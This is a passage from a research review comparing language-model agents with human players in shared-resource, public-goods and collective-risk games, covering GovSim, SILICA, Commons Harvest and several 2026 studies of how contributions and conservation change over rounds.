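Training a model to reason at length before answering also seems to help. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely replicated the original results and also tested Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from a reasoning model. These models did better than their baseline counterparts, and models trained to reason generally outperformed general-purpose models of similar size, although they needed more computation.

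### GovSim with models of 2025 and 2026

More recent results cannot be compared directly with the 2024 scores, because researchers have changed the rules, the prompts or the measures. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, uses three games built on GovSim, with five runs of each game for every model. Without any system of self-governance, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five runs of the first game and GPT-5.4 Nano in four, but neither succeeded in any run of the other two games. The scores depend as much on the game as on the model, so results from one game alone could mislead readers about whether small modern models can manage a commons.

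In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of games, 50 in each of GovSim's three scenarios, with groups of five Qwen3.5-35B-A3B agents. The agents could not talk, which makes the task harder than in the original, where conversation reduced overuse. The paper reports survival as a percentage, evidently of the 12 rounds rather than of the runs, since the lowest score, 8.3%, equals one round in 12 and comes with a total catch of exactly 100.

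With a plain prompt that asked the agents to reason and then act, survival was 46.5% (about 5.6 rounds) in the fishery, 21.3% (about 2.6 rounds) on the pasture and 11.7% (about 1.4 rounds) in the pollution scenario. The model is two years newer than GPT-4o, but groups of its agents that did not communicate still used up the resource well before the end. The fishery was again the easiest scenario.

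The same model did much better with the method that Yuan and colleagues proposed. The method prompts each agent to work out whether the users are competing for the same resource, and then to take its share of a division that all of them can derive independently. Survival rose to 99% in the fishery, 72% on the pasture and 84.5% in the pollution scenario. The model could evidently sustain the resource, but did not reliably do so unprompted. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step about whether the users are competing, the agents divided the full capacity of the pool instead of the part that would grow back, the same mistake that GPT-4o-mini made in the fishery.

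Telling agents about their relationships with one another can also change the outcome. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents in advance how favourably they regarded one another, or how much they trusted or were influenced by one another. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and combined GovSim's measures into one score. In groups of three, wholly positive relations produced clearly higher scores than wholly negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

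However, describing the agents' relations as positive did not always improve results compared with leaving relations out of the prompt. Five-agent groups of GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes scored worse with positive relations. Even describing all relations as neutral could change the results. This complicates comparisons with people, because human participants arrive with attitudes to one another that are not in the instructions, and there is no obvious neutral prompt that reproduces them.

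Another way to test newer models is to have them write a strategy in advance. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. In the regrowing-resource game, each player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. A full stock regrows completely if everyone takes the restrained share, but nothing is left if everyone takes the larger share even once.

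For each game, the researchers collected 512 strategies from each model when it was told to be selfish and another 512 when it was told to serve the group. For both Claude and Gemini, the selfish and group-serving strategies were much more similar in the regrowing-resource game than in the public-goods game, perhaps because a selfish user also needs fish next year, so good advice for that user is partly good advice for the group. But when users in a simulated population copied whichever strategies earned most, larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low total earnings. A selfish fisher has some reason to hold back, but that reason weakens as the number of fishers grows, because each one receives a smaller share of the fish he or she leaves.

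### Overuse measured against a planner's optimum

Emptying a lake in the first month is clearly a mistake, but when a resource declines slowly, it is harder to tell whether its users are being short-sighted or doing as well as their situation allows. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by computing how a planner would use the same resource and how selfish users with different degrees of patience would use it.

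The agents are four households that produce and consume electricity and share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night. Its daytime surplus can cover 7.25 kWh, which leaves it 2.75 kWh short, so the four together are 11 kWh short per round. They can cover the shortfall by drawing on the reserve or reducing their consumption. They can also add some of their daytime surplus to the reserve.

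The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. During the day it regrows by

regrowth = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/60)

where *S* is the energy in it and *r* sets the speed. Regrowth is greatest at *S* = 30 and zero when the reserve is either empty or full. The researchers varied *r* so that the greatest possible regrowth was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh that the households needed. Heavy use could also reduce the reserve's capacity.

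Each agent's goal was to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce everyone's future capacity, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had drawn, and they were not told that the run would last 24 rounds. Each group consisted of four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3), and each condition had ten runs.

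The main measure is the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve falls short of its most productive level. For example, if that level is 30 kWh and the reserve spends half the rounds at 15 kWh and half at 30 kWh, the gap is 0.25. The last two columns of the table show the gap for two types of simulated selfish users, patient and impatient. Patient users value each round at 95% of the round before, and impatient users at 90%. An outcome ten rounds ahead therefore gets 60% of its full weight from patient users and 35% from impatient ones.

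| Greatest regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Patient selfish users | Impatient selfish users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.582 |

When regrowth could meet demand, the agents left the reserve in good condition, so the prompt alone did not make them drain it. When regrowth fell short, all three models overused it. In the harshest condition, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. This later hurt the agents themselves, who had to buy energy from the grid as a last resort and bought between 93% and 99% of it in the second half of the run.

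A planner who valued future rounds at the 95% rate would have kept the reserve at or above its most productive level in every condition. Even at the lowest regrowth rate, the four households needed 11 kWh per round and the reserve could replace 9.17, so each household would have had to use only about half a kilowatt-hour less, or 5% of its nightly needs. In the first 12 rounds, GPT-5.4-mini's groups asked for only 4% more than the greatest possible regrowth, but their reserve still ran out around round 20. As in the lake, a small excess grows over time, here because the reserve also regrows more slowly as it is depleted.

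In the study's comparison with selfish users, patient ones would have sustained the reserve, whereas Hardin argued that self-interest is enough to ruin a commons. The agents' results looked like those of impatient selfish users. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not conclude that the models have a discount rate of 90%, since agents that planned badly, misunderstood the regrowth or failed to coordinate could have produced the same decline. The benchmark users are also simplified. Each sticks to fixed proportions when contributing, cutting back and drawing energy, and they plan for an endless future, while the agents played 24 rounds.

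In the harshest condition, high reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's and Grok's gaps did not change significantly. Van Erven and colleagues' finding that reasoning models do better in GovSim therefore does not hold for shared resources in general.

This shows that the agents could have done better, but it doesn't show whether people would have. No people played the energy game, and people also overuse resources when a better outcome is available, as they did in the appropriation game. Only a study with people and agents in the same environment can show which conserves more.

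### People and GPT-4 agents in the same orchard

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared humans with language-model agents in Commons Harvest, an apple-picking game where a tree disappears for good if someone takes its last apple. The six trees can hold 64 apples in total. The human participants had instructions to collect as many apples as they could.

The bot that picked without restraint was present throughout each game. Random losses occurred once, twice or three times per game. In each loss, every apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of disappearing. Combining the three frequencies with the three probabilities gave the nine scenarios.

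The people generally finished with apples and trees remaining, whether or not they could talk to each other. The GPT-4 agents tended to use up all the apples and trees before the 250-step game ended. Both groups ate at similar intervals, but Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think the outcomes differed because people left the last apples on a tree and the agents took them.

Restraint is easier in Commons Harvest than in GovSim. A player can save a tree by never taking the last apple, which means giving up one apple at a time and needs no agreement with anyone. In GovSim, five fishers have to work out the sustainable harvest and divide it among themselves, and an error of one ton is enough to ruin them. People's success in Commons Harvest is good evidence that they notice and respect a visible point past which a resource cannot regrow. It is weaker evidence that they would sustain GovSim's fish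 stock, particularly since people who could not talk did so badly in the appropriation game.

People also did well over a longer period. In the 1,000-step version with slower regrowth, which only people played, the apples fell to about a quarter of the maximum, but around 60% of the trees survived. The participants had evidently protected much of the stock's capacity to regrow, even though the bot kept picking apples throughout.

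The study's main measure, cooperative resilience, is harder to interpret than the difference in apples and trees. The researchers took four indicators (apples, trees, equality and the time between meals) and divided each one's value in the disrupted game by its baseline from games without disruption. They then combined the results with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is very low. A group that loses all its trees therefore scores badly even if its members shared the apples equally.

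Every group was scored against the same baseline, the median of the typical values for people and agents, with and without communication. This puts everyone on one scale, but it mixes how much a group normally conserves with how well it copes with a disruption. Suppose that people normally leave 40 apples and agents 20, that the shared baseline is 30, and that a disruption halves both numbers. Relative to their own normal levels, the two groups are equally resilient, but against the shared baseline the people score 0.67 and the agents 0.33. The people score higher only because they conserved more to begin with. This is less of a problem here, where the question is who conserves more, than it would be for a claim about resilience.

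The size of the human sample is another reason for caution. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues do not give the number of human groups in their main text, and they calculated the baseline from five episodes per condition. The reported averages and spreads cover nine scenarios that the same participants may have played in sequence. These scenarios are not nine independent tests of whether people conserve more than agents.

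The agents may also have found the game harder to perceive. People saw the trees on a screen and could tell at a glance that only one apple remained. For the agents, a program converted the view into a map of text characters and then summarised the map in words. If the summary mentioned a nearby apple without making clear that it was the tree's last, an agent might destroy the tree without meaning to. The experiment does not separate this kind of error from a lack of restraint. Researchers could do so by giving people the same written summaries, or by asking the agents before each move how many apples the tree had left.

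The biggest reservation is that the agents ran on GPT-4, which did poorly in GovSim. It sustained the resource in one run out of 15, compared with eight for GPT-4o. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the limitations they found may extend to other agents that rely on planning, reflection and memory. The large differences between models in GovSim make this doubtful. A newer model in the same orchard could well save more trees, but it might still not match the people, since silent groups of Qwen3.5 were still using up GovSim's lake in 2026.

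## Contributions to a public good over repeated rounds

The linear public-goods game has no stock that can regrow or collapse, and the payoff rule is the same in every round. Any change in contributions over ten rounds therefore comes from the players, not from the state of a resource. People usually start by giving about half their endowment and then give less in later rounds. Most of the small language models tested also start near half, but then hold steady or give more. Results for larger models are mixed.

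### The human decline

People who play the game once typically contribute 40% to 60% of the group optimum, according to *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey later published in *The Handbook of Experimental Economics*. Some players give everything, some give nothing and others give something in between. These results contradict both the prediction that everyone free-rides and the prediction that everyone gives all they can.

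Ledyard also tabulated the results of an influential repeated experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984). Students at the University of Arizona sat at computer terminals in groups of four or ten and knew they would play exactly ten rounds. The marginal per-capita return was 0.3 in some groups and 0.75 in others. Some students had already taken part in a similar experiment.

| Share of tokens contributed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average of all rounds |
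|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 51% | 47% | 37% | 42% |
| Return of 0.3 | 43% | 26% | 17% | 26% |
| Return of 0.75 | 60% | 67% | 57% | 58% |
| First-time players | 53% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| Experienced players | 49% | 38% | 30% | 37% |

Almost all of the decline came from groups with the low return. When the return was 0.75, so that a giver lost only a quarter of each token contributed, contributions were nearly as high at the end as at the start. The agent experiments below mostly use a return of 0.4, so the low-return groups are the closer comparison.

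In a separate summary, Ledyard lists the last-round figure for this experiment as 19%, which doesn't match his own round-by-round numbers. The ten-round average for groups of four with the low return is also 19%, so he may have copied that figure by mistake. A human baseline taken from the summary would be about half the correct value.

Some experiments produced steeper declines. Ledyard lists one in which contributions fell from 50% to 9% and another from 68% to 8%. But Isaac, Walker and Williams found no effect of repetition in groups of 40 and 100.

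The most systematic review is *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), which combined 27 studies with 711 groups. Contributions were higher when the return was higher, players could communicate, the same people stayed together, the instructions used positive wording, or the players were children. They were lower when endowments were unequal, players had experience, or the experimenter asked players beforehand what they expected others to do. Zelmer's results show which conditions a comparison with agents should hold constant, but not how quickly contributions fall, because she analysed the average level over a session.

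*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) bases its rate of decline in human contributions on data from 96 people in St. Gallen, which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published in 2008. The participants played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each group member. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about eight tokens between the first round and the tenth. Teo puts human contributions in the last round at about 3 tokens, or 15% of the 20 tokens, the same percentage that Bin Tareaf used as the human benchmark in SILICA.

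### Do people learn to free-ride?

Perhaps people give less over time because they learn that giving lowers their own earnings. Ledyard pointed out that someone who must choose a number between zero and the endowment without understanding the consequences might choose one near the middle. That alone could produce an average first-round contribution of 50% of the endowment.

Experienced players contributed less than first-time players in the experiment of Isaac, Walker and Thomas, but they started at 49%, above the 44% at which first-time players had finished. If first-time players had been learning that free-riding pays, they should have started their next session at or below 44%. The comparison is rough, since the earlier sessions may have had different returns, but it suggests that something other than knowledge of the payoffs had changed.

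In 1988, the economist James Andreoni tested within a single session whether contributions decline because players learn the incentives. After ten rounds, he unexpectedly told the players that the game would start again. Contributions jumped back up, most clearly in groups that had stayed together. Players who had learned over ten rounds that keeping a token earns more than giving it were unlikely to have forgotten this so quickly. Kurzban et al. (2001) cite Andreoni's work among the evidence that learning explains some of the decline but not all of it.

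The restart does not rule out strategic giving. A selfish player might contribute early to encourage the others, stop near the end, and start again when a new set of rounds begins. Andreoni's experiment also tested for this. He put players in groups of five and gave each player 50 tokens and a return of 0.5. The Partners stayed in the same group. A computer reshuffled the 20 Strangers after every round, so they had little to gain from encouraging their current group.

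The Partners gave less than the Strangers in every round, whereas they should have given more if early giving were strategic. The Partners' contributions fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8, and the Strangers' from 25.4 to 12.2. Ledyard thought slow learning might still explain the gap, because Strangers face new players each time and so find it harder to work out what is going on. Zelmer's review, however, found that fixed groups contributed more than reshuffled ones across studies. Andreoni's result is therefore good evidence that contributions can fall without strategic motives, but not that such motives never matter.

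Confusion probably accounts for a good deal of giving. In 1995, Andreoni paid some players according to how their earnings ranked against the others', so that the group had nothing to gain from cooperation. From the giving that remained, he estimated that about half of the people who cooperate in the standard game are confused about its incentives, while the other half understand them and give out of some form of kindness. In an experiment by Burton-Chellew and West (2013), people contributed at similar levels even when nobody had told them that their contributions benefited others, so generosity could not have motivated those contributions. People contributed less when the experimenters made the benefit to others more obvious.

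A first-round contribution of 50% is weak evidence of a wish to cooperate, whether it comes from a person or a model, because confusion could also produce it. The rise in contributions after a restart is harder to explain by confusion alone. It makes more sense if people's giving depends on what they expect from others, since a restart can change those expectations at once.

### Imperfect conditional cooperation

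Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) directly measured how players' contributions depend on what others give. Before the players knew what anyone had given, each stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About half of the players were conditional cooperators, who would give more when the others gave more, and about a third were free-riders, who would give nothing whatever the others gave.

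In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) used the same kind of schedule to predict each person's contribution in an actual game from their beliefs about what others would contribute. They concluded that contributions decline because people are, on average, "imperfect" conditional cooperators, who give a little less than others do.

A small shortfall is enough. Suppose that all players start at 50% of their endowment and then give 80% of the previous round's average. Contributions over ten rounds are

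50%, 40%, 32%, 26%, 20%, 16%, 13%, 10%, 8%, 7%.

Contributions can decline without any free-riders, and without anyone learning about the payoffs, if players give slightly less than the previous group average each round. To go from 50% to the human benchmark of 15%, they would have to give about 87% of that average. Contributions can also decline when most players match the average exactly. If three players do so and a fourth gives nothing, the average falls by a quarter every round.

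The same account explains why contributions rise again when the game restarts. After ten rounds, players expect little from the others and give little. If the announcement of a new game leads them to expect that everyone will again start by giving about half of their endowment, they have a reason to do the same.

With one more term, it also explains why contributions usually stop short of zero. Suppose that a player gives a fixed base amount plus a share of what the others gave:

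next contribution = *a* + *b* × previous average

If everyone follows this rule and *b* is below 1, contributions move towards *a*/(1 − *b*). With a base of 1 token and a share of 0.6, this limit is 2.5 tokens. Contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 7 in round two, 5.2 in round three and 2.6 by round ten.

### Small models in SILICA

Bin Tareaf ran SILICA's ten-round public-goods game with twelve open-weight models, each playing in groups of four copies of itself. One model completed only one run. The other eleven completed 30 runs each, and the table lists their average contributions as a share of the endowment.

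| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Programmed conditional cooperator | 48% | 7% |
| Human benchmark | 50% | 15% |

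Eight of the eleven models passed the equivalence test in the first round and none passed in the last. Contributions rose in seven models, did not change in three and fell in one. Qwen2.5-7B's rise was smaller than the ten percentage points that Bin Tareaf required to count a change, but the other six rose by more than 20 points. Qwen3-32B, the model that fell, gave only 15% in the first round, about what people give in the last, so no model started at the human level and then declined as people do.

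The programmed conditional cooperator is a simple algorithm based on the 2001 experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, as if each player had matched about 81% of the previous round's average. This shows that the simulated game can produce a human-like decline when its players respond to one another as people do.

The Roth–Erev learner's contributions fell by only three percentage points. Trial and error based only on a player's own earnings is evidently too slow to produce the human decline in ten rounds. But people can also learn by thinking about the payoffs, which the algorithm cannot do.

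The first-round matches may be weak evidence that the models weighed their own interest against the group's, because a model that simply picked the midpoint of the allowed range would match just as well. Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B both gave half in the first round, with no measurable variation between runs. Human players may also choose the midpoint out of confusion, but their later contributions show that they are reacting to something.

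The lack of a decline does not seem to depend on one particular prompt. Bin Tareaf varied the setup one feature at a time, and in seven of the eleven models none of the variations produced a decline. The level of contributions was less stable. Presenting the agent's description as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 percentage points, although the table added no information about the game.

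All of these models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Bin Tareaf switched off the deliberation mode of the Qwen3 models, and the only model trained to reason at length completed just one run. The results are therefore weak evidence about large models or models that reason before they answer. Even within this range, size had no consistent effect, since larger Qwen3 models gave less in the last round and the larger Qwen2.5 model gave more. Bin Tareaf also worked alone, and his human benchmarks come mostly from students at Western universities.

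### Agents that respond to others but do not decline

Teo's June 2026 study comes closer to an explanation because it separates how a model responds to others from what it does over ten rounds. He tested one model family, Qwen 2.5, at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He also varied the output's randomness, the numerical precision, the prompt's wording, and whether the model had received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. He ran 24 groups of four for each of the 360 combinations, to match the human sample.

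The prompt included the number of rounds, ten, and every player's contribution in each earlier round, so the agents had much the same information as the people in St. Gallen. Yet at every size, average contributions rose slightly, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions declined in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with a prompt about competing against rivals, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round.

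The two studies agree on the direction but not on the level of contributions. With ordinary wording, groups of Qwen2.5-7B gave 78% of their endowment in the last round in Teo's study and 48% in SILICA, while groups of Qwen2.5-14B gave 62% and 79%, respectively. The game was the same, so a percentage from one setup is a poor guide to how much a given model contributes in general.

Teo then asked the models a question similar to one that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had asked people, which was how many tokens they would give if the other three players each gave 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. For every extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, the 7-billion one 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32-billion one 0.47 to 0.70. The human range that Teo cites is 0.5 to 0.7. The largest model responded to hypothetical partners about as strongly as human conditional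 cooperators do, but its contributions in the actual game did not fall.

Teo explains this behaviour by describing the models as "static level-k players". In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Teo argues that a model recognises the kind of game, adopts the level it learned in training to associate with that kind, and stays at that level without revising its beliefs about the other players.

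The label fits this game badly because a selfish player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so every level from 1 upwards should contribute zero. A stronger response to others, which Teo treats as a sign of deeper reasoning, looks more like conditional cooperation. His evidence that play stays flat does not depend on the label.

Teo's slopes also cannot rule out another explanation for a flat path. Suppose that, in the rule above, an agent adds a share of 0.6 to a base of 4 tokens instead of 1. A group that starts at 10 tokens would stay at 10, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, even though its agents could be watching one another closely and adjusting every round. To distinguish this from a failure to update, a researcher would need to know the base as well as the slope.

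A further experiment supports Teo's view more directly. He told some agents that the game would continue after each round with a probability of 80%, instead of ending after ten rounds. The largest instruction-tuned agents gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in this version, which makes sense because cooperation has more time to produce returns. But when the prompt for the fixed game announced the final round, they kept giving their usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, whereas people partly cut back at that point. The agents apparently took account of the type of game but not of which round they were in. Smaller models didn't distinguish between the two versions.

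This too is the work of one researcher, still in draft, on a single family of models that had already been superseded.

### Larger models

Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which some larger models stopped cooperating in the last round of finite games. He accepts that the ability to reason backwards from the end of a game may appear only in models larger than those he tested.

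*When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of deception in repeated games, reports average payoffs over ten rounds of a public-goods game. They rose from 5.00 to 6.07 with Claude, fell from 5.99 to 5.21 with Llama, and stayed close to 5 with GPT. In a linear game, average payoffs rise and fall with average contributions, so contributions probably followed the same trends. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) suggests that models trained to reason often free-ride.

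For newer models, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* includes a 20-round game in which each contribution is doubled and shared equally among the group. Players see only how many others contributed in the previous round. The group's total earnings differed widely between Claude, Gemini and GPT strategies, but these totals don't show whether contributions rose or fell over the rounds.

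The small models in SILICA and in Teo's study mostly do not reduce their contributions over the rounds, but larger models vary, so the lack of decline cannot be generalised to all language-model agents. A decline also would not show that the agents are conditional cooperators, since agents that reason backwards from a known last round could produce a similar curve. Andreoni's design would help to separate the two explanations. If researchers reshuffled the groups after every round, agents that give for purely strategic reasons should contribute little from the start, whereas conditional cooperators should still begin high and decline.

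### High giving and human-like giving

An agent can differ from people in ways that benefit its group. When all four players in SILICA's game contribute the same amount *c*, each earns 20 + 0.6*c* points in that round. The table uses this formula to calculate earnings for several of the paths above, assuming that contributions change linearly from the first round to the last.

| Path | Share contributed | Earnings per player over ten rounds |
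|---|---|---|
| Complete free-riding | 0% | 200 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% to 0% | 209 |
| Human benchmark | 50% to 15% | 239 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% throughout | 260 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% to 99% | 289 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 100% throughout | 320 |

Human contributions decline over the rounds and capture about a third of the possible gain from cooperation, whereas contributing 50% in every round would capture half. There is no reason to train this decline into agents meant to maintain a shared service.

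The same flat contributions are an error when a researcher uses agents as stand-ins for people. A simulated village of Gemma agents would suggest that a voluntary repair fund grows without rules, when a real one would probably run short and need them. Bin Tareaf concludes that such simulations can suggest how an interaction might begin but should not be used to predict how it develops.

High contributions do not necessarily indicate a cooperative disposition. Qwen3-4B contributed everything in every round of the public-goods game but never cooperated in SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a closely related game. Qwen1.5-7B was contributing 89% by the end of the public-goods game but cooperated in only 7% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

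The results of steady giving also depend on who else is in the group. A human conditional cooperator soon starts to give less when someone free-rides, which limits the free-rider's advantage but can end with nobody contributing and everyone earning 20 points. Three agents that keep giving everything alongside one free-rider are exploited, but they still earn 24 points each, more than they would if cooperation collapsed. With two free-riders, the two remaining givers earn 16 points each, less than if nobody contributed, so they would do better to give less, as human conditional cooperators do.

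## How contributions respond to risk and to other players

Steady giving in the linear public-goods game shows that agents depart from self-interest, but it doesn't show whether they would give less if giving became less useful. The collective-risk game tests this better. A group must raise a fixed sum or risk losing everything, and the experimenter can lower the risk until raising the sum is no longer worth the cost.

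### The collective-risk game

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches the target of 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group wipes out all their savings with probability *p*. Players don't get their contributions back in either case.

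If everyone pays an equal share of 20 units, or two per round, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise nothing, which is 40(1 − *p*) on average. Paying is better when

20 > 40(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 1/2.

When the risk is 10%, a player who contributes nothing keeps 36 units on average, so contributing the equal share is a bad deal. That average falls to 4 units when the risk is 90%.

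If the other five players pay 20 each, the group needs exactly 20 more, so the sixth player faces the same comparison. Everyone paying the equal share is therefore a Nash equilibrium when the risk is at least one half. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium at any risk below 100%, because one player's 40 units cannot reach the target alone. So even when the risk is high, a player has a reason to pay only if the others will too.

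Players also have room to bargain over who pays. At 90% risk, a player would do no worse on average by paying 36 units so the group reaches the target than by paying nothing and letting it fail. Three players could pay 36 each and the other three 4 each, and nobody could gain by changing only their own total. A player who contributes little early on can hope that the others will make up the difference, but if several players do this, the group may miss the target.

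### People at three levels of risk

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* and had ten groups play it at each of three risk levels. Five groups reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%. The groups that failed at 90% missed the target only narrowly.

People evidently responded to the risk in the direction implied by the calculation. They were still far from the best outcome at 90% risk, where the five failing groups contributed most of the money needed to avoid the lottery but still faced it. Narrowly missing the target is worse for the players than giving nothing, because they lose their contributions and have the same chance of losing the rest.

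Success also depends on knowing the target. In a later human experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, people still cooperated when they were unsure how much damage missing the target would cause, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know what the target was. The agents in the next experiment always knew the target, so they could divide it by six.

### Five models from zero risk to certain loss

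*Cooperation Without Adaptation* covers 3,950 games with five production models. In the basic design, six copies of one model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%. The table shows the average contribution per agent at four of those levels, and how often groups reached the target at the lowest and highest risks that Milinski and colleagues used with people.

| Player | Paid at 0% risk | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Target reached at 10% | At 90% |
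|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | – | – |
| People | – | – | – | – | 0% | 50% |

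Four of the models contributed about the equal share at every positive risk, and the fifth, Grok, contributed much more. Every model except GPT also contributed at zero risk, where a contribution reduces the contributor's own earnings and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain it. GPT's agents contributed only when there was some risk, but they contributed as much at 10% risk as at 90%.

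A group may reach the target because its members weigh the risk and respond to one another, or because they all follow a habit that happens to suit the game. At 90% risk, both lead to the same result. In 99.7% of cases, Gemini's agents paid exactly two units in every round, whatever the risk. At 90%, each agent was certain to keep 20 units, 16 more than the average from paying nothing, and their groups never failed, whereas half of the human groups did. At 10%, each agent would have kept 36 units on average by paying nothing, so the same habit left them 16 units worse off.

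Strong risk aversion could account for some of the payments at low risk. The researchers calculated that a player would need a relative risk aversion of at least 0.85, on a standard measure, to prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. At a value of 1 or more, the possibility of ending with nothing outweighs any gain, so even a tiny risk justifies paying. But risk aversion can't explain payments at zero risk, where the choice is between a certain 20 units and a certain 40.

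Success rates don't show how differently the other models played. Grok's groups always reached the target, on average in about the seventh round, but each agent contributed another 13 units after that. Across all risk levels, they lost 80% of the payoff they could have had. Qwen's agents almost always contributed two units in each of the first nine rounds, but 95% of them contributed nothing in the last. Their groups reached the target in 2 of 110 games, although all of them would have reached it if every agent had repeated its ninth-round contribution. At 90% risk, each agent's expected payoff was about 2.2 units, compared with 4 if nobody had contributed.

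### Prompts, questions and a selfish goal

Besides hinting at the equal split, the basic prompt told the agents that the group "must" reach the target and gave them no goal of their own. An agent could reasonably treat reaching the target as its task, so the researchers changed these parts of the prompt.

Removing the hints did not reduce any model's contributions. Gemini's agents still almost always contributed two units per round. Qwen's agents contributed nearly twice as much as before and reached the target in every game, but their average expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 because they contributed too much. Replacing phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster" with neutral wording made little difference at zero risk, where four models still contributed about the equal share or more.

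Telling the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered had a much larger effect:

| Paid when the prompt stated a selfish goal | At 0% risk | At 10% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude's and Gemini's agents almost entirely stopped paying when there was no goal to protect, so at least part of their earlier giving depended on that goal. They still paid the full share at 10% risk. Only GPT's agents paid little at low risk and the equal share at high risk, the closest any of the five came to the human pattern. Qwen's agents paid half the equal share at 90% risk, so they spent money but never reached the target.

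It is debatable whether this prompt makes a fairer comparison with people. People in a paid experiment know that their decisions affect their own earnings, but nobody tells them to care only about those earnings. The researchers also tested only one wording of the goal, used only groups of identical copies, and did not test the opposite instruction, to maximise the group's earnings. They therefore can't tell how much of the change came from having a clear goal and how much from being told to be selfish.

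The agents' choices did not always match what the models could work out when asked. In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether paying two units every round and reaching the target had a higher average payoff than paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their agents kept paying almost the same amount. Qwen and Grok mostly answered that keeping the money was better. A very risk-averse agent could give the correct answer about averages and still pay when the risk was 10%, so the payments at zero risk are stronger evidence of a habit than this mismatch.

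### Richer games with risk

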